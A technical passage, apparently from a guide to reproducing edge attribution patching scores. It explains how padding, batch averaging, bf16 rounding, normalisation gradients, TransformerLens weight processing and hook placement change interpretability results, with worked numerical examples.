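The default can also break the metric. If the code tokenizes the answers " are" and " is" and takes the first token of each, it gets the start token both times. The logit difference is then zero on every prompt, and so is every score. According to the library's notes, most off-by-one position errors come from this setting, and it should be turned off for fragments of a larger prompt.

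A start token can also appear twice, for instance when a chat template contains one and the tokenizer adds another. Comparing the token IDs that enter the two models catches all of these errors, none of which can be found by comparing the prompt strings.

The clean and corrupted prompts in a pair also need to have the same number of tokens, because EAP subtracts their activations position by position. Suppose the corrupted version of "The keys on the cabinet" is "The key on the old cabinet", which is one token longer. If the code runs each prompt separately without padding, the activation arrays have different lengths and the subtraction stops with an error. In a padded batch, the subtraction runs without an error but misaligns some of the tokens. Right padding lines up "cabinet" with "old" and a padding token with "cabinet". Left padding lines up "cabinet" with "cabinet", but "keys" with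 "on". Left and right padding therefore give different scores, and neither set measures the effect of changing the noun's number.

Paired prompts can easily end up with different numbers of tokens. A tokenizer may split one name into two tokens and keep another whole, and the same word can become a different token with a space in front of it. Joining two strings can also change the tokens at the join. Counting tokens in the finished prompts is therefore safer than counting them in the parts of a template.

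### Averages within batches and sums across them

The EAP function in auto_circuit averages the metric over the prompts in a batch, computes each edge's score from that average, and adds up the scores across batches without dividing by the number of batches. With 100 prompts, each edge's total is 10 times its mean score if the batch size is 10, and 4 times if it is 25.

Every edge gets the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change, but the set of edges above a fixed threshold may. An edge with a mean score of 0.01 has a total of 0.10 at batch size 10 and 0.04 at batch size 25. With the cutoff of 0.077 that Syed and colleagues use on one task, the edge is in the circuit at batch size 10 but not at 25. Changing the batch size to fit a smaller GPU would therefore change the circuit.

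A smaller last batch is a more serious problem because it can change the ranking. With 100 prompts and a batch size of 30, the batches hold 30, 30, 30 and 10 prompts. Each batch average counts equally in the sum, so a prompt in the last batch has three times the weight of a prompt in the other batches. Suppose edge A scores 1 on each of the first 90 prompts and 0 on the last ten, while edge B scores 0 on the first 90 and 4 on each of the last ten. The true means are 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, but the sum of the batch averages is 3 for A and 4 for B, so B ranks higher.

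At batch size 33, the last batch holds a single prompt, which counts as much as all 33 prompts in a full batch. Shuffling the data changes which prompt that is, so the scores vary with the random seed. To correct the error, the code can multiply each batch's score by its number of prompts, sum the results and divide by the total number of prompts. Dropping the last batch also restores equal weights, but it discards data, and teams with different batch sizes will discard different prompts.

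Batching errors can be specific to one method. gsarti (2021), in *Inconsistent batching for DiscretizedIntegratedGradients attributions*, reported that Inseq, a library for scoring input tokens, gave a sentence different scores when it was processed alone and when it was in a batch of four. The maintainers had already fixed batching elsewhere in the library, so the suspected cause was the code for this variant of integrated gradients. gsarti first blamed how the gradients were scaled, and a year later pointed to how the code constructs intermediate points for a batch. The issue was still open in July 2023.

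### Rounding

Small differences remain even when the padding and averaging are right. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Why do the value of logits change*, a user replying to nnethercott reported that the logits changed each time they ran one prompt through Llama-3-8B-Instruct alone, then as two copies in a batch, then as three. The copies are all the same length, so padding can't be the reason.

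*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the order of additions can matter by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The format keeps seven binary digits after the leading one, so the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds back to 1.0. In fp32, the ordinary 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

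The batch size can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, which split a long sum into pieces, add the pieces in parallel and combine the results. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how kernels choose the split according to the size of the input, so the same operation can add the same numbers in a different order in a different batch. This happens in matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation. Attention kernels also differ in how they divide the keys and values. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces through the code one case in which the batch size determines the number of splits, and therefore which part of the prompt each split adds up.

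*God Does Not Play Dice* distinguishes dependence on batch size from run-to-run variation, where repeating the same batch on the same machine gives a different answer because parallel additions finish in an unpredictable order. Run-to-run variation is uncommon in forward passes of current language models, but attribution also needs a backward pass, so it's worth running the same batch twice before concluding that batch size caused a difference. PyTorch's deterministic mode suppresses run-to-run variation, but it doesn't make results independent of batch size.

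Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect of batch size on residual stream activations. Khatri left-padded all texts to 128 tokens, so padding stayed the same and only the batch size (4, 8 or 16) changed. The table gives the median size of the change at the last prompt token, relative to the size of the activation.

| Model | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.17% | no change in at least 99.9% of cases |
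| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 0.13% | no change in at least 99.9% of cases |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.49% | unusable | 0.00005% |

The other 16-bit format, fp16, keeps three more binary digits than bf16, which should make its rounding errors 2³ = 8 times smaller. The measured ratios are 7.8 and 7.7. But fp16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and Gemma's activations exceed that, so most of Gemma's stored values were NaN. The exact agreement in fp32 may not hold on other hardware. Khatri ran Llama and Qwen in fp32 on one type of GPU and Gemma on another, and so can't tell whether the model or the GPU explains the difference.

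A 1% change in an activation can cause a much larger percentage change in a score, because EAP subtracts two activations that are often similar. Suppose one coordinate is 10.0 on the clean prompt and 9.8 on the corrupted one. An error of up to 0.1 in each can turn the true difference of 0.2 into anything from 0 to 0.4. Khatri found no consistent direction in the noise, so much of it should cancel over many coordinates and prompts. Khatri didn't measure gradients, though, so this finding is only a rough guide to attribution scores.

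It helps to run the clean and corrupted prompts at the same batch size. The two prompts usually share their first few words, and at those positions the true difference between their activations is zero. If the batch shapes match, the computed difference should be zero too. If the code runs clean prompts in batches of 16 and corrupted ones in batches of 4, it multiplies rounding noise at those positions by the gradient and adds the result to the score.

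Rounding also affects the metric. Yuan and colleagues give an example of two bf16 runs on the same question. The model assigns "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other. The logit difference between the two words falls from about 0.125 to zero. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so one rounding step in one logit could account for the whole change. This is a particular problem for exact activation patching, which subtracts one value of the metric from another. If the logits are in that range and stored in bf16, a patch with a true effect of 0.05 will usually register as 0 or 0.125. Attribution patching doesn't do this subtraction, so it avoids this source of error.

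Near-ties can also change the dataset, because researchers often keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. Khatri found that changing the batch size altered the model's most likely next token on 2.1% of texts in bf16, 0.4% in fp16 and none in fp32. Two teams that filter the same prompts at different batch sizes may therefore average scores over slightly different sets of prompts. Saving the list of prompts that pass the filter avoids this.

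LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes replacement kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention whose results don't depend on batch size. These kernels are for the forward pass in serving, so a team that wants reproducible attribution scores would have to check the gradients separately.

### Expert routing

Some models turn small rounding errors into large ones. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral, each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest routing scores. Suppose two experts compete for the last place with scores of 2.001 and 2.000. An error of 0.002 can reverse their order, and the token then passes through a different MLP. The output changes by the full difference between the two experts, however small the original error was. An expert that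 loses its place also drops out of the gradient calculation for that token, so the scores of its edges can fall to zero. (Features that switch on or off near a threshold cause similar trouble.)

TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that, for Mixtral in half precision (a 16-bit setting), the absolute error in the logits relative to the default model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. This figure compares two implementations, not two batch sizes. It also pools all the logits, so it gives little idea of the error on tokens that switched experts. The documentation recommends loading the model without rewriting its weights, or using a more precise number format.

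### Separating padding from rounding

Two comparisons can help find the cause of a difference. The first is between a prompt run alone and the same prompt run in a batch with others of exactly the same length. Neither run needs padding, so a difference points to rounding or to the way the code combines the examples in a batch. The second comparison adds a longer prompt to the batch, so the shorter ones need padding. If the result changes only then, the mask and the position numbers are the first things to check. A small change doesn't prove that either is wrong, because padding also lengthens the array and can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers.

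A third option is to pad a single prompt and leave the batch size at one. In *Bug Report*, a 2026 report on Hugging Face about a model that accepts images, a user found that adding seven padding tokens this way corrupted the logits as badly as in a batch of two, which ruled out batch size as the cause. Text-only prompts did not show this corruption, but padding still moved at least one logit by 0.5 to 0.66. A team that expected differences of 0.001 would have mistaken each of these shifts for a bug.

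Bergson, a library that uses gradients to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, automates the first two comparisons. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* describes a diagnostic that tests for divergence caused by padding and for divergence in batches of equal-length sequences, then tries increasingly strict settings until it finds one that works for the model. It also checks for doubled start and end tokens. The documentation attributes the divergence to the optimised attention kernels, so each recommended setting replaces them with an implementation built from ordinary matrix operations. That is enough for some models, but others also need fp32, which fits the evidence that matrix multiplication and normalisation depend on batch size too. A faster version of the fp32 setting uses TF32, which rounds the inputs to matrix multiplications.

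The table gives the time Bergson needed to process 500 documents on an A100 GPU.

| Setting | Pythia-160M | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| bf16, optimised attention | 31.2 s | 45.5 s |
| bf16, plain attention | 31.0 s | 53.9 s |
| fp32 with TF32, plain attention | 27.5 s | 54.0 s |
| Full fp32, plain attention | 40.6 s | 141.2 s |

For the larger model, full fp32 takes about three times as long as the bf16 baseline, while the TF32 setting adds only 19%. Some models need neither setting, so the documentation advises running the diagnostic first. Comparing two implementations often takes only a few prompts, which makes full fp32 practical even on models where it would be too slow for a whole dataset. Double precision reduces the rounding errors further.

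## Normalisation layers and processed weights

Two programs can run the same tokens through the same model in full precision, get the same next-token probabilities and still return different attribution scores. Their backward passes may treat normalisation layers differently, or one program may have rewritten the model's weights when it loaded them.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

In most transformers, each attention layer and MLP normalises the residual stream before reading it, and a last normalisation comes before the logits. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

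$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The model learns the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$. Llama uses RMSNorm, which has no mean subtraction and no bias:

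$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{r}\odot\gamma, \qquad r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}$$

With no gain or bias, LayerNorm turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1), while RMSNorm turns it into (0.85, 1.13). Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* that the two give the same output for any vector whose mean is zero.

One can merge the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias into neighbouring layers. The division is harder to merge because the divisor ($\sigma$ or $r$, called the scale) depends on the input.

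### Freezing the scale

Changing the input to a normalisation layer changes both the numerator and the scale that divides every coordinate. An ordinary gradient includes both effects. Frozen normalisation treats the scale as a constant by detaching it from the gradient calculation, which leaves only the effect through the numerator. This doesn't change the forward pass, so comparing logits or activations can't show whether a program freezes the scale.

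For $x = (3, 4)$ under RMSNorm without a gain, the scale is $\sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.54$. If the metric is the first output, its value is 3/3.54 ≈ 0.85. Adding (3, 4) to the input doubles both the input and the scale, so the output doesn't change. The full gradient, (0.181, −0.136), correctly predicts no change. The frozen gradient, (0.283, 0), treats the scale as constant and predicts a rise of 0.85.

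If we subtract (3, 4) instead, the input becomes zero and the output falls by 0.85. The frozen gradient predicts this fall exactly, while the full gradient again predicts no change, so neither gradient is always more accurate.

We get zero whenever a metric depends on $x$ only through a normalisation layer. Rescaling $x$ then doesn't affect the metric (ignoring $\epsilon$), so the metric's full gradient has a dot product of zero with $x$. Since $x$ is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, the dot products of their contributions with the full gradient also add up to zero. With a frozen scale, the dot products add up to the output instead, apart from any bias.

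Suppose component A writes (3, 0) and component B writes (0, 4). The table compares the two kinds of score with the exact effect, which is the output with the component minus the output without it.

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gradient × contribution | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Full gradient × contribution | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Exact effect | 0.85 | −0.57 | 0.28 |

B writes nothing to the first coordinate, but it lowers the first output by increasing the scale. The full score includes this effect because it measures how the output responds to a small change in each component. The frozen score measures only how much of the output each component supplied, so it omits the effect.

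Attribution patching, EAP and EAP-IG use the ordinary gradient, so they differentiate through the normalisation scale unless the code detaches it. Attribution graphs freeze the scale. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) stops the gradient at normalisation denominators, attention patterns and MLP outputs, so the total input to each feature exactly equals the sum of its incoming edges. Direct logit attribution, an older method, also freezes the scale. It takes one component's output, applies the final normalisation with the scale from the normal run, and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits.

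The omitted effect can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares direct logit attribution with the exact direct effect of removing each attention head's output just before the final LayerNorm. On 1,000 text sequences, the average error for GPT-2 small was 49% of the average effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

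Their choice of metric, the logit of the correct token, may account for part of that 49%. If removing a head reduces the scale by 1%, every logit grows by about 1%, whatever the head wrote. A logit of 50 then rises by about 0.5, but a logit difference of 3 rises by only about 0.03, so the error for logit differences could be much smaller. TransformerLens' own notes, *further comments*, nevertheless suggest that one can mostly treat the scale as a constant, except when the circuit under study makes up a sizeable fraction of the residual stream's norm.

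Some neurons act mainly by changing the LayerNorm scale. Confidence neurons, in the last MLP, have large output weights but push all logits by about the same amount, so a frozen-scale score for a logit difference will be close to zero. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their means, one neuron at a time. The loss changed clearly in the original model but not at all in the version without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place also reduced the effect, so removing LayerNorm may not explain the whole reduction.

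Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small did not reduce attribution patching's error, although LayerNorm could be expected to cause much of that error too, since the full gradient vanishes along the direction of the residual stream. They patched the residual stream before each layer on 480 IOI prompts, and compared the model without LayerNorm with one they had fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. They suspect that the model's other nonlinearities cause the error. The test covered only the whole residual stream, so it is weaker evidence about individual heads.

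### When a rewritten model keeps its scores

Several of the rewrites that TransformerLens applies to a model's weights replace an activation $z$ with $Az + c$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ a constant vector, and adjust the later weights to compensate. Write $\Delta$ for the change in $z$ between the clean and corrupted prompts. After the rewrite the change is $A\Delta$, because the constant cancels, and the gradient is $A^{-\top}\nabla M$. Their product is the same as before:

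$$(A\Delta)^\top\left(A^{-\top}\nabla M\right) = \Delta^\top \nabla M$$

In one dimension with $A = 2$, the change doubles and the gradient halves.

This argument applies to the complete product and little else. The size of an activation or a gradient can change, as can the scores of single coordinates if $A$ mixes them. Scores with a zero baseline can also change, because the activation difference is then $0 - z$ and the constant no longer cancels. Two teams that both replace an activation with zero are making different interventions if their versions of the activation differ by a constant.

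### Folding the normalisation weights

The gain and bias of a normalisation layer feed into a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$. Folding merges them into that layer:

$$W_{\text{new}} = \text{diag}(\gamma)\,W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = b + \beta W$$

The normalisation layer then only subtracts the mean and divides by the scale. Under LayerNorm, the folding step also takes each set of weights that multiplies the normalised vector and subtracts the set's mean from it. Subtracting the same number from every weight in a set doesn't change the output, because the normalised vector has mean zero.

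Folding changes only the activations between the normalisation and the linear layer. The residual stream, the outputs of heads and MLPs, and the gradients at those places don't change. EAP scores therefore stay the same if the code takes gradients before the normalisation. They change if it takes gradients after the normalisation, because folding multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by its gain but leaves the source's output the same.

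The library skips this step for mixture-of-experts models. Its advice to load Mixtral without weight processing in half precision also applies to other 16-bit models, presumably because rewriting the weights rounds them again. The version 2 source code appears in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*.

### Centring the weights that write to the stream

The second step centres the embeddings and the output weights and biases of attention layers and MLPs, so that every vector a component adds to the residual stream has its mean subtracted. An output of (3, 1), for example, becomes (1, −1).

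Removing the mean from the residual stream discards information, so it isn't an invertible change of coordinates and needs a separate argument. LayerNorm subtracts the mean before anything reads the stream, so adding the same number to every coordinate of its input has no effect. The coordinates of the gradient before the normalisation therefore sum to zero, and its dot product with the discarded part is also zero. Removing the mean leaves the score unchanged with a corrupted, mean or zero baseline, and also with a frozen scale, provided that the code still differentiates through the mean subtraction.

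Jiang and colleagues use the same fact to convert LayerNorm transformers into RMSNorm ones. If the embeddings and all output weights are centred, the residual stream always has mean zero, so the two normalisations agree. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to determine when the same replacement is possible in other kinds of network.

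The argument fails for a model trained with RMSNorm, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean and so its output depends on it. For example, centring (3, 4) gives (−0.5, 0.5). LayerNorm maps both vectors to (−1, 1), but RMSNorm maps the first to (0.85, 1.13) and the second to (−1, 1). Centring therefore changes what the model computes, and the resulting scores describe a different network. The error may be hard to notice, because the mean of the residual stream tends to be small in trained models, even with RMSNorm.

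The version 2 loader handles ordinary RMSNorm models correctly. It folds the gain but doesn't fold a bias or centre the reading weights, and it issues a warning and skips centring the writing weights. The version 3 reference, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, also advises against folding biases or centring reading weights under RMSNorm. A team whose script switches on centring of writing weights may still have a Llama model with uncentred writing weights, because the loader overrides the option.

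The version 2 code seems to mishandle a few older models that use LayerNorm inside the network but RMSNorm before the unembedding. The loader doesn't centre their writing weights, but the folding step still centres the reading side of the unembedding, which is safe only after a LayerNorm. Comparing such a model's log-probabilities with and without processing would show whether processing changes its output.

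OLMo 2 is another exception because it doesn't normalise the residual stream before each layer. In TransformerLens version 3, the older loader switches off both folding and centring for this model.

### Centring the unembedding

The third step subtracts the average over the vocabulary from the unembedding weights and biases. On any given prompt, this subtracts the average logit from every logit. This equal shift doesn't change the differences between logits, or the probabilities and log-probabilities that the softmax produces.

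Centring does change a single logit, because it subtracts the average logit from it. If a component raises the logit of "are" by 2 and the average logit by 1.5, its score falls from 2 to 0.5. Centring can also change how components rank. A second component that raises the logit of "are" by 1 and doesn't affect the average still scores 1, so it ranks below the first component before centring and above it afterwards.

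Some models limit the size of their logits with a soft cap, a smooth function that flattens large values. Shifting the logits before the cap changes the differences between the capped logits, so the older loader switches this step off for those models.

### Folding the value biases

An attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors, and each value vector may include a constant bias. The weights add up to 1, so this bias adds the same constant to the head's output on every prompt. The fourth step moves the constants of all heads into the output bias of the attention layer:

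$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_h b_V^h W_O^h$$

Folding the value bias leaves the layer's total output the same but changes each head's share of it by a constant. Suppose a head's output in one direction is 1.5 on the clean prompt and 1.2 on the corrupted one, and 1.0 of each comes from the value bias. If the gradient is 2, the score with unprocessed weights is (1.2 − 1.5) × 2 = −0.6. After folding, the outputs are 0.5 and 0.2, and the score is still −0.6. A mean baseline also leaves the score unchanged, because the mean contains the same constant. But with a zero baseline, the score changes from −3.0 to −1.0.

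Exact patching shows the same difference. Setting the head's output to zero removes the constant in the original model but leaves it in the layer's bias in the processed model.

The size of the constant also depends on whether the normalisation weights are folded. Folding a LayerNorm bias into the value weights creates a new value bias, even in a model such as GPT-Neo that had none. If value biases are folded too, this new bias also moves into the layer's output. Two teams that both fold value biases can therefore get different zero-baseline scores if only one also folds the normalisation weights.

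A fifth step, off by default, rewrites each head's query, key, value and output matrices in an equivalent form with orthogonal rows or columns. It leaves clean-minus-corrupted scores for the whole head unchanged but alters scores for single coordinates inside the head. It doesn't support rotary position encodings.

### The change of default in version 3.0

Earlier versions of TransformerLens applied the first four steps by default. Larson announced in the April 2026 release note for version 3.0 that processing is now opt-in. The new loader keeps the weights as Hugging Face publishes them, and users who want the old behaviour have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model.

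TransformerLens version 3 keeps the older loader, which processes weights by default, so the version number alone doesn't show whether the weights were processed. In the migration guide, one line replaces the old loader with the new one, and a second line adds the call that processes the weights. A team that changes only the first line will run its old analysis on unprocessed weights. For a LayerNorm model, EAP scores for a logit difference should match the old ones up to rounding, but scores for a single logit or with a zero baseline may not.

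The function rewrites the weights in place, so recovering the originals requires reloading the model. It has a setting that restores the old hook names without changing the weights, which the library's tests use to distinguish errors caused by weight processing from other numerical errors.

Centring the unembedding is the processing step that shifts a model's logits. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that logits won't match Hugging Face's after processing, but it attributes the mismatch to folding. Folding leaves the logits unchanged in exact arithmetic, as do centring the writing weights under LayerNorm and folding the value biases. A team that wants to check a processed model against the original can compare log-probabilities instead, or leave the unembedding uncentred.

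### Why raw weights can give wrong direct logit attributions

The same page states that raw weights give "different (wrong)" results for direct logit attribution. Processing doesn't change the model's predictions, but the attribution results differ because processing allows a shortcut that isn't valid on raw weights.

Suppose a component writes $c = (3, 1)$, the scale at the final LayerNorm is 2, the gain is (1, 3), and the unembedding vectors of the two candidate tokens differ by $u = (1, 1)$. To get the component's direct contribution to the logit difference, we subtract the mean of $c$, leaving (1, −1), and divide by the scale to get (0.5, −0.5). We then multiply by the gain to get (0.5, −1.5) and take the dot product with $u$, which gives a contribution of −1.0.

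With processed weights, we can skip subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain. Folding the gain into $u$ gives (1, 3), and centring those weights gives (−1, 1). Dividing $c$ by the scale and taking the dot product gives (1.5, 0.5) · (−1, 1) = −1.0, the same answer as the full calculation. Using this shortcut with the raw $u$ gives (1.5, 0.5) · (1, 1) = 2.0, which has the wrong sign and size.

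Raw weights give the right contribution to a logit difference if the code applies the full LayerNorm with a frozen scale. The shortcut of not applying the full LayerNorm can fairly be called wrong, but the other two processing steps only change what the attribution includes. With raw weights, the attribution for a single logit includes whatever the component adds to all logits, and the attribution for a head includes its constant value bias. Processing doesn't remove the approximation error from freezing the scale, because none of the steps changes the scale.

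The table assumes that nodes are whole heads and MLPs, that gradients come from before the normalisation, and that the model has no soft cap. The last column uses the shortcut.

| Processing step | Corrupted minus clean, logit difference | Corrupted minus clean, single logit | Zero baseline, logit difference | Direct logit attribution, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding normalisation weights | Same | Same | Same | Changes: adds the missing gain and, under LayerNorm, removes the mean |
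| Centring writing weights, LayerNorm | Same | Same | Same | Changes unless folding has already removed the mean |
| Centring writing weights, RMSNorm | Changes, because the model changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Centring the unembedding | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Folding value biases | Same | Same | Changes for heads | Changes for heads |

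## Hook placement: where activations and gradients are read

Folding the normalisation weights leaves EAP scores unchanged only if the code reads gradients before the normalisation layer, which depends on where the hooks are placed. Two programs with the same formula and weights can still disagree because a hook in one is one operation later than in the other.

### Forward and backward hooks

A forward hook runs when the model computes the activation at the hook's location, and receives that activation. A backward hook at the same location runs later, when the code differentiates the metric, and receives the metric's gradient with respect to that activation. EAP uses forward hooks on its sources and backward hooks on its targets.

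TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a named layer that returns its input unchanged. A function attached there can store the tensor and return nothing, which does not change the computation. If it returns a tensor, that tensor replaces the original.

### Same space, same branch

EAP's product of change and gradient is meaningful only if a small vector added to the source's output arrives unchanged at the point where the code takes the gradient, so that the change and the gradient are in the same space. If the model applies a function in between, a small change $\Delta$ in the source's output arrives as roughly $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the function's matrix of first derivatives, and the code has to include $J$ in the product.

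A common mistake is to multiply a change in the residual stream by the gradient taken after the normalisation layer. In the earlier RMSNorm example, where the metric is the first normalised coordinate, the gradient after the normalisation is (1, 0). For a source that writes the whole input, (3, 4), the product is 3, instead of 0.85 with the scale frozen or 0 with the full gradient.

The wrong score is 3.54 times the frozen one because the code never divided by the scale. The scale varies with the layer, the token position and the prompt, so the mistake can change the ranking of edges, which a constant factor would not. If the scale is 2 in an early layer and 20 in a late one, the mistake inflates edges into the late layer ten times as much. The code still runs without an error because the vectors before and after the normalisation have the same shape. One way to catch the mistake is to compute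 scores for a logit difference with and without folded normalisation weights. If the scores differ by more than rounding error, the gradient hook is probably in the wrong place.

A gradient can also be read in the right space but on the wrong branch. Suppose the stream carries a number $r$, an MLP adds $2r$ to it, and the metric is the result, $3r$. The gradient at the stream is 3, because a change there reaches the metric both through the MLP and directly. The gradient at the MLP's input is 2, and this is the one needed to score an edge into the MLP. The activation is $r$ at both points, so comparing activations won't reveal the mistake. The hook has to be on a copy of the stream that feeds only the target.

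### The points in one block

The table is ordered from the input of a GPT-2 block to its output and uses the names in the older TransformerLens loader. The last column applies when the nodes are whole heads and MLPs.

| Hook | What it holds | Use in EAP |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_resid_pre` | Stream entering the block | None: its gradient covers every later reader |
| `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input`, `hook_v_input` | Each head's copies of the stream, before normalisation | Gradient for edges into heads |
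| `ln1.hook_normalized` | Stream after normalisation | None |
| `attn.hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | Queries, keys and values | None |
| `attn.hook_attn_scores`, `hook_pattern` | Attention before and after the softmax | None |
| `attn.hook_z` | Each head's weighted average of values | Change for edges out of heads, once projected |
| `attn.hook_result` | What each head adds to the stream | Change for edges out of heads |
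| `hook_attn_out` | Sum over the heads, plus a bias | None |
| `hook_resid_mid` | Stream after attention | None |
| `hook_mlp_in` | The MLP's copy of the stream, before normalisation | Gradient for edges into the MLP |
| `mlp.hook_pre`, `hook_post` | Neurons before and after the activation function | None |
| `hook_mlp_out` | What the MLP adds to the stream | Change for edges out of the MLP |
| `hook_resid_post` | Stream leaving the block | Gradient for edges into the logits, in the last block only |

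Models with rotary position encodings have two more points, `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`, which hold the queries and keys after rotation. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) shows that models which also normalise their queries and keys can do so between `hook_q` and `hook_rot_q`. The tensors at these two points have the same shape, so code that pairs a change at one with a gradient at the other runs without an error but returns a wrong number.

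Version 3 of the library keeps the old names as aliases for new ones, and its documentation is inconsistent about where they point. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists both `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out` as aliases for the attention layer's output. These can't be the same, because `hook_resid_mid` is the stream after attention, which also contains everything that entered the block. The alias table in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* correctly points `hook_resid_mid` to the input of the second normalisation layer.

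The same table maps `hook_mlp_in` to the input of the MLP module. In Hugging Face's GPT-2, that module receives the stream after normalisation, so this alias would produce the same error as in the RMSNorm example. With compatibility mode on, TransformerLens's `hook_mlp_in` is supposed to give the stream before normalisation, but the user has to enable this hook separately. A team can check this by comparing the activations at `hook_mlp_in` and `hook_resid_mid`, which should be equal in GPT-2.

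### The reference code for EAP

The EAP function in auto_circuit is short enough to use as a specification. It takes gradients at the query, key and value inputs of every head, at the input of every MLP, and at the residual stream after the last block, in each case before the normalisation layer.

An attention head uses the residual stream to compute queries, keys and values, so each of these three inputs needs its own hook. A single hook on the head's shared input returns the sum of the three gradients, so effects of opposite sign can cancel. For example, if a source's scores through the query, key and value inputs are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, the single hook gives a score of only 0.2 because the two largest effects mostly cancel.

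The last gradient point is on the stream itself. This is correct only after the last block, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding read the stream. At any earlier point, other branches would contaminate the gradient. Moving this hook past the final normalisation would break the same-space rule for every edge into the logits.

The function attaches its backward hooks, runs the clean prompts, differentiates the loss and only then removes the hooks. It collects the clean and corrupted activations in two further forward passes, so it uses three where two would be enough. It also puts the model into training mode. Anyone who ports the code to Hugging Face's GPT-2 should leave that line out, because training mode turns on dropout, and the gradient, the clean activations and the corrupted activations would each be computed with a different random set of activations zeroed.

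auto_circuit keeps this function mainly to validate a faster one, and a test in the library checks that their outputs are identical. The faster method adds $\alpha(z' - z)$ to the target's input and differentiates the metric with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 0$. By the chain rule, the result is the usual product of change and gradient. This version has a practical advantage: setting $\alpha = 1$ patches the edge exactly, so a team can check the placement by running the patch.

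### A head's output before and after its projection

In GPT-2 small, a head's output has 64 numbers per token at `hook_z`, before the output matrix, and 768 at `hook_result`, after it.

The score for a whole head is the same before and after the output projection, provided that the change and the gradient are both read at the same point. Suppose the head's attention-weighted average is a single number that changes by 2, the output matrix is (1, 3) and the gradient in the residual stream is (0.5, −0.5). After the projection, the change is (2, 6) and the score is 2 × 0.5 + 6 × (−0.5) = −2. Before the projection, the gradient is 1 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.5) = −1 and the score is 2 × (−1) = −2.

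Edge scores need the vector after the output projection, because the target's gradient is in the space of the residual stream. If the code multiplies one head's 64 numbers by a gradient with 768, it stops with an error. But Hugging Face's code concatenates the averages of all the heads before projecting them, and 12 heads of 64 numbers make 768. A hook on that concatenated vector returns an array with the same shape as the gradient but in a different space, so the multiplication runs and the scores are meaningless. The sizes also match in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads of 128 numbers and a residual stream of 4,096.

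`hook_result` takes a lot of memory. For GPT-2 small it stores 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per token in each layer, which is why TransformerLens computes it only on request. Storing `hook_z` and applying each head's output matrix when needed uses less memory. Turning on `hook_result` also changes the order of the additions, so the logits can differ in their last digits.

In code moved to the version 3 loader, the first thing to check is the shape of `hook_result`. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists it as an alias for the attention layer's whole output, with no head dimension. If that is accurate, old code that indexes head 5 will instead read the layer's output at coordinate 5 of the residual stream.

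### Architectures that break a copied hook list

In GPT-J, Pythia, Phi and several other model families, attention and the MLP run in parallel. Both read the residual stream as it enters the block, so `hook_resid_mid` doesn't exist, and code that uses it fails. Copying GPT-2's edge list to Pythia can be worse, because the code may still run and score edges that don't exist. In GPT-2, heads feed the MLP in their own layer, but in Pythia they don't. If the code multiplies a head's change of 2 by that MLP's gradient of 0.5, the edge scores 1.0, although its true effect is zero.

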